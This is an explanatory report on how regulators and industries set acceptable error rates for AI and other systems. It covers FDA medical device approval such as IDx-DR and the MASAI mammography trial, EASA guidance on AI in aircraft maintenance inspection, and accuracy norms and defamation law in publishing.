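### Why the FDA accepted 13 misses in 100

The FDA reasoned that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can still find a case the first one missed. A false referral leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The system also did better on the worst cases, detecting 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, or 47 of 51 when the researchers included the scans.

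Many cases are also missed without the system. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. If half of 100 patients with retinopathy saw a doctor who found 73% of cases, doctors would find about 37 cases. The system would find 87 if it tested all 100. The comparison is rough, because the studies covered different patients and some people will ignore a referral. But the gap is large enough that the system could find more cases than doctors even if it were considerably worse than the trial suggested.

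The FDA expected some of the patients the system missed to get a diagnosis at their annual eye examination, but much of the case for the system is that people skip those examinations. A negative result might also make patients less likely to go.

Repeat screening may also help less than expected, because a patient whom the system misses today will probably get the same result tomorrow. In a separate study of consistency, staff photographed 24 patients ten times each, and 23 of them got the same answer every time. If errors were independent, the chance of missing the same patient twice would be 0.13 × 0.13, or under 2%, but correlated errors would make it higher. A later screening helps mainly because the disease has got worse and become easier to see.

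The company designed the trial with advice from the FDA, and the trial's goals reflected the agency's requirements. The FDA therefore had far more say over the error limit than US bank supervisors have over most models. But the 85% goal applied only to that trial. The FDA's rules for all later systems of this type require makers to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but set no minimum for either. They also don't require makers to keep measuring sensitivity after sale, so once clinics are using a system, the tolerance has no measurement period and no consequence for exceeding it.

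### Severity, probability and the maker's own criteria

Before a regulator reviews a device, the maker has normally assessed its risks under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The maker sets criteria for acceptable risk, lists what could go wrong and compares each risk with the criteria.

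In the example above, 13 in 1,000 screened patients wrongly get the all-clear. Suppose one in 20 of them suffers serious vision loss before anyone finds the disease. The probability of that harm is

0.013 × 0.05 = 0.00065

or 6.5 in 10,000 patients. A maker that accepts serious harm to one patient in 1,000 would pass this risk, while one that accepts it in only one in 10,000 would have to do something about it. It should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. If the risk still exceeds the criteria and the maker can't practicably reduce it further, it can weigh that risk against the medical benefit. If the benefit isn't greater, the risk remains unacceptable.

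ISO 14971 doesn't specify whether the limit should be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, so a maker can set loose criteria, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. The main difference is that the FDA examined IDx-DR's risk analysis alongside the results of a clinical trial, while a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 requires no such trial.

A related standard, IEC 62304, covers how companies develop medical software. Since an amendment in 2015, it has sorted software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, after taking into account safeguards outside the software:

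- **Class A:** a failure can't create an unacceptable risk
- **Class B:** a failure could cause an injury, but not a serious one
- **Class C:** a failure could cause serious injury or death

The maker has to assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a software fault. A higher class requires more detailed design, testing and records, but not higher accuracy. A model can miss patients even when all its code works correctly. Innolitics lists both standards among those that AEYE Health applied to a later retinopathy system.

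European device law goes further than ISO 14971 by requiring makers to reduce risks as far as possible, even if the risks already meet the maker's criteria. But it defines this as reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The developer of the chest-pain classifier would therefore not have to add the second model that delayed every flag by an hour if the delay did more harm than good.

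### No worse than two radiologists

Researchers can use a non-inferiority trial to test whether a new method is at least about as good as current practice, instead of aiming for a fixed sensitivity. They choose in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and then check whether the results rule out a larger loss.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods, and excluded 19 from the analysis. According to The ASCO Post's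 *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, this left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93 women). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

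The margin was 20%, so the results had to rule out a larger increase in interval cancers. They did so narrowly, as they are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They therefore don't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and they would have failed with a margin of 15%. A 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and whether that is tolerable is a matter of judgement.

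A trial that only looked for a significant difference would be much easier to pass. With a tenth as many women and the same ratio, the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 2.2. The researchers could report no significant difference even though AI might have more than doubled the number of interval cancers. A non-inferiority margin prevents such a small trial from counting as reassurance.

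Radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity needs some care, however. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

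With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

(The small difference from the published 73.8% comes from rounding.) If AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but some may still have been harmless, so the interval cancer rate is a better main outcome.

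The two trials used very different limits, and both were reasonable for their purpose. IDx-DR could be useful with a sensitivity of 87% because many of its patients would otherwise get no eye examination. In MASAI, two radiologists already read each woman's mammogram as standard, so the researchers had to show that AI wouldn't make screening much worse.

### Changing a device after approval

Retraining a model may change its error rate. In 2018, the FDA had IDx-DR's maker write a protocol for deciding when a change was big enough to need a new submission. Under the agency's current guidance, a maker can also get approval for future changes in advance. The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined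 Change Control Plan* (2025).

National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes the three parts of a change plan. For example, a company that wanted its retinopathy system to work with a second camera would describe the change, explain how it would retrain and test the model, and assess how the change could affect safety and effectiveness. It might promise to release the update only if sensitivity stayed above 85% on a new set of patients. If the FDA approved the plan and the update passed, the company could release it without another submission.

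A plan like this applies a limit from one trial to each update it covers. But if each update may be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 87% to 82% without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this.

The FDA has been slower to finish its broader guidance on AI devices. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the official notice of the draft, describes recommendations on what makers should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. The comment period ended in April 2025. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on its second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October, when the agency made finishing it a top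 priority for fiscal year 2027.

MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the draft also covers monitoring after sale for problems such as drift. Michelle Tarver, the FDA's device chief, said developers must train their algorithms on data that reflects the patients in the intended use, and should validate them in such patients. Monitoring would address the lack of a time period in IDx-DR's tolerance, but the guidance remains a proposal until the FDA finishes it.

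### Decision support that needs no review

Some medical software doesn't need FDA approval. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to clinicians isn't a medical device if it meets certain conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software can't analyse medical images, so a system like IDx-DR doesn't qualify. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

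On 6 January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will no longer enforce device requirements merely because software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program that reads a patient's records and recommends one antibiotic might now avoid review if no other drug is suitable.

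Critics of the previous version, from 2022, had argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the law. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" in the new version. The program may present only one antibiotic because it has wrongly excluded the others. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

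The maker of software outside the FDA's review doesn't have to show the agency an error rate. The hospital has to decide how many bad recommendations it will accept, much as a bank does with its models, and it relies on doctors to stay alert enough to notice the bad ones.

Generative AI is harder to classify, because the same chatbot could draft a letter or suggest a diagnosis. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. US bank examiners now use similar factors, which suggests that sectors could share a way of ranking uses by risk even if they accept different error rates. Taylor reports that the FDA plans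 to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year.

### Recalls

Once a device is on sale, recalls provide some evidence of how well approval works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (about 6%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for comparable devices in general. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm the study's numbers.

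Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A newer study makes this link look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
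| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. But devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so part of the difference may come from the type of product. After adjusting for such factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's chance of being recalled in its first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were very uncertain. Better testing plausibly prevents recalls, but these data don't show how many.

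Recalls are also a poor measure of a model's error rate. Users will quickly complain about a scanner that overheats, but if a retinopathy system misses 20% of cases instead of 13%, there may be no complaints, because the patients it misses believe they are healthy.

### Clearing new devices by comparison with old ones

Critics of the FDA's system most often object to the 510(k) pathway, which most AI devices have used to reach the market. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and doesn't necessarily have to test it prospectively on patients. IDx-DR had no suitable predecessor, so its maker had to use a different pathway, De Novo, and show that the device was safe and effective in its own right.

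Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something patients experience, such as death, serious illness or disability. They object that the FDA can clear a new device on the basis of a weakly tested one, then use the new device as the basis for clearing another.

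If four successive products in such a chain each caused 20% more missed cancers than the one before, the last would cause about twice as many as the original (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07). This is only an illustration, because the FDA doesn't apply a general 20% margin to these comparisons, but errors can accumulate this way whenever each product has to be non-inferior only to its immediate predecessor.

The figure of three devices somewhat overstates the lack of evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in FDA summaries, so they could have missed later ones. They also didn't count diagnostic accuracy as a patient outcome, which would exclude even IDx-DR's trial of 900 patients. Ren and colleagues found some kind of clinical performance study for 505 of their 903 devices, although that is a much lower bar than a trial of patient outcomes.

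Evidence of accuracy can be enough to show benefit when doctors already know that finding and treating a disease early helps. This is true of retinopathy, so a later system that finds the disease equally well should bring much the same benefit. Accuracy is less convincing evidence for a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, because a correct prediction helps only if someone can act on it. A device that finds many more mild cases may also need evidence that it improves patients' outcomes, since treatment might not help those patients.

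Clearance by comparison doesn't have to mean weak testing. The FDA's rules for retinopathy software require clinical performance data from later makers as well as the first. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE Health's system in more than 1,200 patients. The criticism of weak testing applies more strongly to device types without such FDA rules.

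Requiring an outcome trial for every device would be impractical. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and few companies could repeat that for each new product. Lee and colleagues suggest either prospective testing before clearance or temporary clearances that expire unless the maker provides confirming data. The second option seems promising for devices whose errors take years to appear, because patients could benefit in the meantime and regulators would tolerate unconfirmed error rates only for a limited time. For now, the FDA is moving slowly. On its list for the 2026 fiscal year, guidance on choosing older devices for comparison and on using clinical data in 510(k) submissions was still "under construction".

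## Aircraft maintenance: single misses are allowed for, repeated misses are not

Engineers expect aircraft inspectors to miss some cracks, so they schedule inspections so that a later one will probably find a missed crack while it is still harmless. This works only if each inspection is a fresh chance to find the crack. IDx-DR nearly always gave the same result when staff repeated the test on a patient. A model that reads images of aircraft parts just as consistently could miss the same crack at every inspection until the part breaks.

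### Several chances to find a crack

Engineers call this approach damage tolerance. They assume that cracks will form, then use tests and calculations to work out how fast a crack grows and how long it can get before the part can no longer carry its required loads. Inspections have to take place after the crack is long enough to find and before it reaches that critical length.

Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from 5 mm, a length that inspectors usually notice, to its critical length. If they inspect every 4,000 flights, they have three chances to find it. Overlooking a 1 mm crack doesn't count as a miss, because the schedule doesn't depend on anyone finding a crack that small.

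### Finding 29 flaws out of 29

Longer cracks are easier to find, so an inspection method's probability of detection depends on the size of the flaw. To compare methods, engineers often quote the flaw size for which the evidence gives 95% confidence that a method detects at least 90% of flaws.

The simplest demonstration uses 29 samples that each contain a flaw of the chosen size, mixed with sound samples so that inspectors can't pass by flagging everything. The method passes if they find all 29 flaws. If it really found only 90% of such flaws, the chance of passing would be

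0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

or just under 5%. With 28 samples, the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high. This is the same calculation as for 29 error-free trials and a 10% error limit. If the test allows for one miss, it needs 46 samples.

Good methods often fail this test. A method that finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. Engineers therefore usually test flaws of many sizes and fit a curve to the results, which makes better use of the samples.

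Passing also doesn't show whether a method would miss the same flaws repeatedly. A method might find 90% of flaws because each flaw has a 90% chance of detection at every inspection, or because it always finds nine flaws in ten and never finds the tenth. A test that presents 29 different flaws once each can't distinguish these methods, although their results would differ greatly over several inspections.

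### One model, three inspections

If each inspection misses 10% of the cracks that are long enough to find, and the misses are independent, then out of 1,000 such cracks, 100 remain undetected after one inspection, ten after two and one after three. If a model misreads the same 100 cracks every time, all 100 remain undetected after the third inspection.

A real model would probably fall somewhere in between. In this table, some cracks are invisible to the model, and it misses the others at random, at whatever rate brings the total for one inspection to 100:

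| Cracks the model can never find | Left after one inspection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 11 |
| 50 | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even if only a tenth of the misses repeat, about 11 times as many cracks remain as with independent inspections. In general, if m is the chance of missing a particular crack, the share left after three inspections is the average of m³ over all cracks. This equals the cube of the average m if all cracks are equally hard to find, and is greater otherwise.

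A more accurate model can therefore be more dangerous. If it misses only 2% of cracks, but always the same ones, it leaves 20 of the 1,000 undetected after three inspections. Inspectors who miss 10% at random leave about one. Inspecting more often doesn't help, because the model would still miss the same 20 after six inspections.

The table may make models look worse than they are, because cracks grow. A model that misses a crack at 5 mm may well find it at 20 mm. Growth helps less if the model missed the crack for a reason other than its size, for example because the crack runs along a row of rivets and the model mistakes it for part of the row. The table also makes people look better than they are, since inspectors who follow the same instructions in the same badly lit corner are likely to miss some of the same cracks.

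A model can repeat its mistakes across a fleet as well. If an airline uses it on 200 aircraft of the same type, several of them may be growing the same kind of crack in the same place, and the model may be unable to recognise it on any of them. The airline can estimate how many misses repeat by having different people photograph the same flaws from different angles and at different temperatures, then counting those the model misses every time. It can also alternate between methods, such as thermal images and ultrasound, that are unlikely to miss the same flaws.

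### Where one in a billion comes from

A 10% miss rate may seem odd in an industry that allows each type of system failure that could destroy an aircraft no more than once in a billion flight hours.

The engineers who derived that limit started from accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of their systems caused roughly 10% of these. New designs should do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. A manufacturer couldn't check this total until it had analysed every system, so the engineers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

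(1/1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

European certification guidance describes the assumption of 100 as arbitrary. The limit is therefore based partly on how safe aircraft once were and partly on a convenient way to divide up the work. It is still useful because it gives manufacturers a figure they can apply to one failure at a time.

The two limits differ so much mainly because of what happens after an error. If the flight controls fail during landing, there is no later chance to correct the error. Inspections can be much less reliable because a crack missed at one can still be found at the next, 4,000 flights later. An accident happens only if a crack forms and every inspection misses it.

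Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 develops a dangerous crack in a certain place during a life of 60,000 flight hours. If three inspections each miss 10% of such cracks independently, they leave 0.1% undetected, and a crack will reach its critical length about 1.7 times in every 100 billion flight hours. If a model misses the same cracks every time, 10% go undetected and the rate rises to 1.7 in every billion hours. The one-in-a-billion target doesn't formally apply to structural cracks, and a real aircraft can crack in many places. But the example shows how imperfect inspections can together make the risk very low, and how repeated misses can make it 100 times higher.

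### A second person's check

Mechanics can also create faults, for example by connecting a control cable the wrong way round. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines a critical maintenance task as work on an aircraft in which an error "could directly endanger the flight safety". EU rules require maintenance organisations to have a way of catching errors after such a task, usually an independent inspection by a qualified person who didn't do the work. US rules for airlines similarly forbid people from carrying out required inspections of their own work.

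EU rules also require organisations to minimise the risk of repeating an error in identical tasks. The danger of such repetition was clear in 1983, when an Eastern Air Lines jet nearly crashed. It lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had fitted the same part to each without its rubber seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed in Miami. Having three engines normally protects an aircraft if one fails, but it gave little protection here because the mechanics had made the same mistake on all three.

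AI could weaken an independent inspection without breaking the rule about who performs it. Suppose a mechanic asks a model how to connect a cable, and the inspector later asks the same model whether the connection looks right. If the model has learned the wrong arrangement, both may sign for the faulty work. To keep the checks independent, a maintenance organisation would need to separate the software as well as the people.

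### Planning inspections for corrosion

EASA's AI concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024), includes two worked examples from maintenance. One is a model that helps decide when to inspect for corrosion.

Airlines now inspect each area for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they adjust according to what they find across the fleet. But two aircraft of the same age may have been exposed to very different conditions. One may have spent years in a dry climate, while the other flew through coastal rain, was de-iced often and carried seafood. EASA's hypothetical model would combine data on this exposure with earlier inspection results to estimate the corrosion risk in each part of each aircraft. An engineer could then inspect high-risk parts earlier and low-risk parts later. Postponing an inspection saves money and time on the ground, and avoids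 the damage that mechanics sometimes cause when they open up a structure.

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people:

- **Level 1A** provides or analyses information.
- **Level 1B** supports a person's decision.
- **Level 2** makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight.
- **Level 3** operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

The corrosion model could be Level 1A or 1B. EASA distinguishes between a weekly report on the aircraft's condition and a warning when an area passes a threshold. It chooses Level 1A because the system only advises the engineer and doesn't suggest an action. If the system scheduled inspections without human involvement, it could be as high as Level 3A.

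Even Level 1A systems can do harm, because an error in planning can do more damage than an error in one inspection. Suppose corrosion takes 12 years to grow from detectable to dangerous, and each inspection independently misses 10% of it. Inspecting every four years gives three chances to find the corrosion and leaves 0.1% undetected. If a model's incorrect output leads an engineer to inspect every six years instead, there are only two chances, and 1% remains undetected. That is ten times as much, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

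EASA points out that people can always inspect an area even if the system hasn't flagged it. But they have less reason to do so when the system reports that the area is low-risk. The model will also get little data on areas where it has postponed inspections, much as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Inspecting a random sample of the low-risk areas on the old schedule would reduce this problem, but it would also reduce the savings.

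### Finding damage in thermal images

EASA's other example is a portable infrared camera that helps inspectors find damage in composite parts. An inspector typically warms the part and photographs it in a cooler room. Trapped water and separated layers show up in the image because they store or conduct heat differently from undamaged material. The model highlights suspicious areas and estimates the type and severity of the damage. It might also retrieve earlier repairs and the largest damage allowed at that spot, which inspectors now have to look up in handbooks.

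This is a Level 1B system. The inspector still signs off the inspection and decides whether the part is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs repair or a closer look. EASA expects the model to make inspections more consistent, because people's attention varies over the day and much maintenance takes place at night.

The model has to be trained on a particular type of structure, material and damage, and each configuration is strictly limited to the structure it suits. A version for carbon-fibre panels, for example, wouldn't be suitable for bonded aluminium. EASA compares this to the restrictions on human inspectors, who also qualify only for certain methods on certain structures.

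#### Calibration on reference defects

Inspectors already calibrate their equipment on test pieces with artificial defects, whose type and size the aircraft manufacturer specifies. EASA applies the same idea to the model. The user trains it on a data set the manufacturer has defined, then shows that it classifies all the standard samples correctly.

This connects the model to an error limit that someone other than its developer controls, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't do. But passing a calibration test is weaker evidence for a neural network than for an ultrasonic probe. A probe that correctly detects 3 mm and 5 mm defects will usually detect a 4 mm one, because the physics is the same. A network may have memorised the samples, particularly if they were in its training data, and then fail on a real defect with a less regular shape.

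The number of samples matters too. A model that classifies five out of five defects correctly could still have a detection rate as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence. EASA's concept paper also covers how developers should choose training and verification data and test a model's robustness. The maintenance organisation needs evidence of both, as well as the calibration result.

#### Equivalent detection capability

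EU rules let an airline use inspection equipment other than what the manufacturer specifies if the maintenance organisation has verified that it is equivalent. EASA concludes that the rules implicitly allow equipment with AI, provided that the organisation shows the approving authority that the equipment has "equivalent detection capability".

The FDA similarly clears new devices by comparing them with old ones. Here, though, each replacement is compared with the equipment in the manufacturer's instructions, so small losses shouldn't accumulate from one replacement to the next.

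It is less clear what has to be equivalent. If the old method and the model each find 90% of flaws in a single inspection, their detection capability is equivalent in the ordinary sense. But after three inspections, the old method might leave 0.1% of flaws undetected if its misses are independent, while the model might leave 10% if it misses the same flaws each time. A fair comparison would cover the whole inspection schedule and test whether the model repeats its misses. It would also test the model together with inspectors, because they decide what to do with its output.

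#### Inspectors who trust the model

EASA warns that inspectors may become complacent and check less thoroughly when the model has found no defect. It adds that missing damage can affect safety, since many inspections exist to find damage before it reaches a critical size. But it argues that as long as a person makes the final decision, these risks are tied to human factors, which safety management systems already address.

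A calculation suggests that this is too comfortable. Suppose inspectors working alone miss 10% of flaws at random, while the model always misses the same 10%. When the model highlights a real flaw, the inspector always confirms it. The results then depend on how carefully inspectors check everything else:

| Inspection | Missed in one inspection | Missed in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 10% | 0.1% |
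| With the model, checking the rest as carefully as before | 1% | 0.01% |
| With the model, finding only 45% of what it misses | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| With the model, checking only the highlighted areas | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, an inspector who has become half as good at finding unmarked flaws still misses fewer flaws in a single inspection with the model than without it. A trial that compared single inspections would therefore make the model look like an improvement. After three inspections, though, about 17 times as many flaws remain with the model as without it. To leave no more flaws than before, inspectors would have to find, at each inspection, about 78% of the flaws that the model misses.

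One way to keep inspectors attentive is to have them record their own findings before they see the model's. This takes time, and some of the expected benefit of using the model is a lighter workload. An airline could instead occasionally add known defects to the images, without highlighting them, and measure how many its inspectors find.

### When a tool needs qualification

In a September discussion paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool is dependable enough for its job. EASA also suggested that if people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

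Suppose a language model drafts a list of steps for replacing a pump, and an engineer checks every step against the approved manual and looks for any that are missing. The engineer should catch any error before it reaches the aircraft, so an expensive study of how often the model makes errors has little point. If the engineer only skims the draft, the aircraft's safety depends on the model's error rate, so somebody should measure that rate.

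The principle sensibly starts from how people use a tool, but "fully" and "independently" are both hard conditions to meet. An inspector using the thermal camera will naturally check every area the model highlights, so false alarms get checked. The output is fully verified only if the inspector also examines every unmarked area as carefully as if there were no model, because that is where any misses will be. The check is not independent if the checker uses the same model, or another model with the same gap in its training data.

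Full verification also removes much of the reason to buy some tools. The corrosion model saves money by letting an airline postpone inspections. When the model indicates that an area can wait, the only certain way to check is to inspect the area now, which costs as much as ignoring the advice. An airline that wants the savings has to rely on the model, so it should expect the model to need qualification under the principle.

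Other tools are easier to check. At one of EASA's AI conferences, Lufthansa Group presented a troubleshooting assistant that uses a large language model. If such an assistant traces a fault to the wrong valve, a mechanic who replaces that valve and tests the system will usually find that the fault is still there. This is a much better check than reading the assistant's explanation, although it may not work for faults that come and go.

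EASA warns in the same paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". That warning fits EASA's principle better than its treatment of the thermal camera did, which relied heavily on the inspector's final decision. The principle is not yet a rule. EASA presents its approach as a reference for other authorities rather than a model to copy unchanged.

### Rules still in draft

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends Issue 02's guidance to Level 3 systems and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Level 3 matters for maintenance because it would cover operations with no person present, so the argument that an inspector makes the final decision would no longer apply.

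EASA is developing the binding requirements in a separate project. Aviation comes under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so EASA has to write the Act's requirements into aviation rules. The terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 02 as the basis, so the reasoning in the two maintenance examples could influence the final rules.

EASA published its first proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* says it covers Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data, with guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that it also allows controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety, so the aim is for AI to do no worse than existing practice,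 much as in the MASAI trial.

The comment period closed on 10 March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA still hadn't published its responses in September. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Until it does, maintenance organisations have a general account of trustworthy AI but little binding detail on how to show that a camera's detection capability is equivalent.

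Industry engineers are working on their own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and SAE International, an American engineering society, is developing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

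EUROCAE (2026) describes ED-324 as the first international standard to set out the industry's best practices for developing aeronautical products that use AI. It is a process standard, so it should help manufacturers show how they built and tested a model. It may be less useful to an airline checking whether its inspectors have stopped looking at the parts of an image that the model left unmarked.

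Halldale reports that the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon were all members of the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favoured working within existing aviation rules, introducing AI gradually and using industry standards. The roadmap also separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. For an inspection tool, neither type is clearly safer. A fixed model keeps the detection rate its maker demonstrated, but it also keeps missing the same flaws until someone retrains it. A model that keeps learning might start to find them, but the airline would have to keep checking that it hadn't stopped finding others.

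## Publishing: no stated error rate, and correction after the fact

Publishers, like airlines, expect that someone will find some of their errors later. An airline's inspection schedule depends on an estimate of how many cracks each inspection will miss, but a newspaper has no such estimate for its mistakes, and press codes don't require one.

Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, quote the codes of four journalism organisations. The US Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to "exercise care to avoid inadvertent error", and the Swiss Press Council requires journalists to correct any article that proves wholly or partly false. None of the four codes sets a maximum error rate. Academic journals and book publishers don't appear to state one either.

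### What publishers have instead

A newspaper editor takes responsibility for what the paper prints. Reporters check their facts, editors question anything doubtful, and a lawyer may read a story that accuses someone of a crime. If a mistake still gets through, the paper can print a correction. Under the US society's code, journalists should also admit mistakes and correct them promptly, as Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* points out.

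Academic journals send papers to outside experts for peer review before accepting them. A journal can later correct a paper or retract it, which means telling readers not to rely on it. Book publishers depend more on their authors, who usually promise in the contract that the book won't break the law. A publisher can fix a mistake in the next printing, but people who own the first printing will still have the mistake in their copies.

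A correction policy requires editors to correct each error but doesn't limit the number of errors, so an editor who corrects 100 articles a month complies with the code as fully as one who corrects two.

### Defamation punishes carelessness more than error

Defamation is a false statement that harms someone's reputation. In the United States, whether a publisher has to pay damages for defamation depends largely on how careful the publisher was.

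The leading case is New York Times v. Sullivan, which the Supreme Court decided in 1964. A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. It contained several mistakes, such as saying that Martin Luther King had been arrested seven times rather than four. A jury awarded the commissioner $500,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award, reasoning that some false statements are inevitable in free debate and that punishing all of them would discourage true ones.

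Since then, public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The New York Times could have found the mistakes by checking its own files, but the court considered its failure to do so negligence at most. Under Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), states can let private individuals win by proving only negligence, but must still require proof of some fault.

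Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a restaurant owner has a conviction for fraud. If a court clerk gave the reporter the wrong file, the owner may well lose the case, even though the report is false and has emptied the restaurant. If the reporter relied on an anonymous message and never called the court, the owner has a much better chance. (English law is harder on publishers, who generally have to prove that a damaging statement was true or rely on another defence.)

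This resembles a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, because the court examines how the publisher worked, not how often it makes mistakes. But a careless publisher can lose a great deal of money, while a company with a poor management system may not.

### Half of newspaper stories contain a mistake

In 1936, Mitchell Charnley cut 1,000 articles out of three local newspapers and asked the people quoted in them to look for errors. They found errors in 46% of the articles. Researchers have used the same method ever since.

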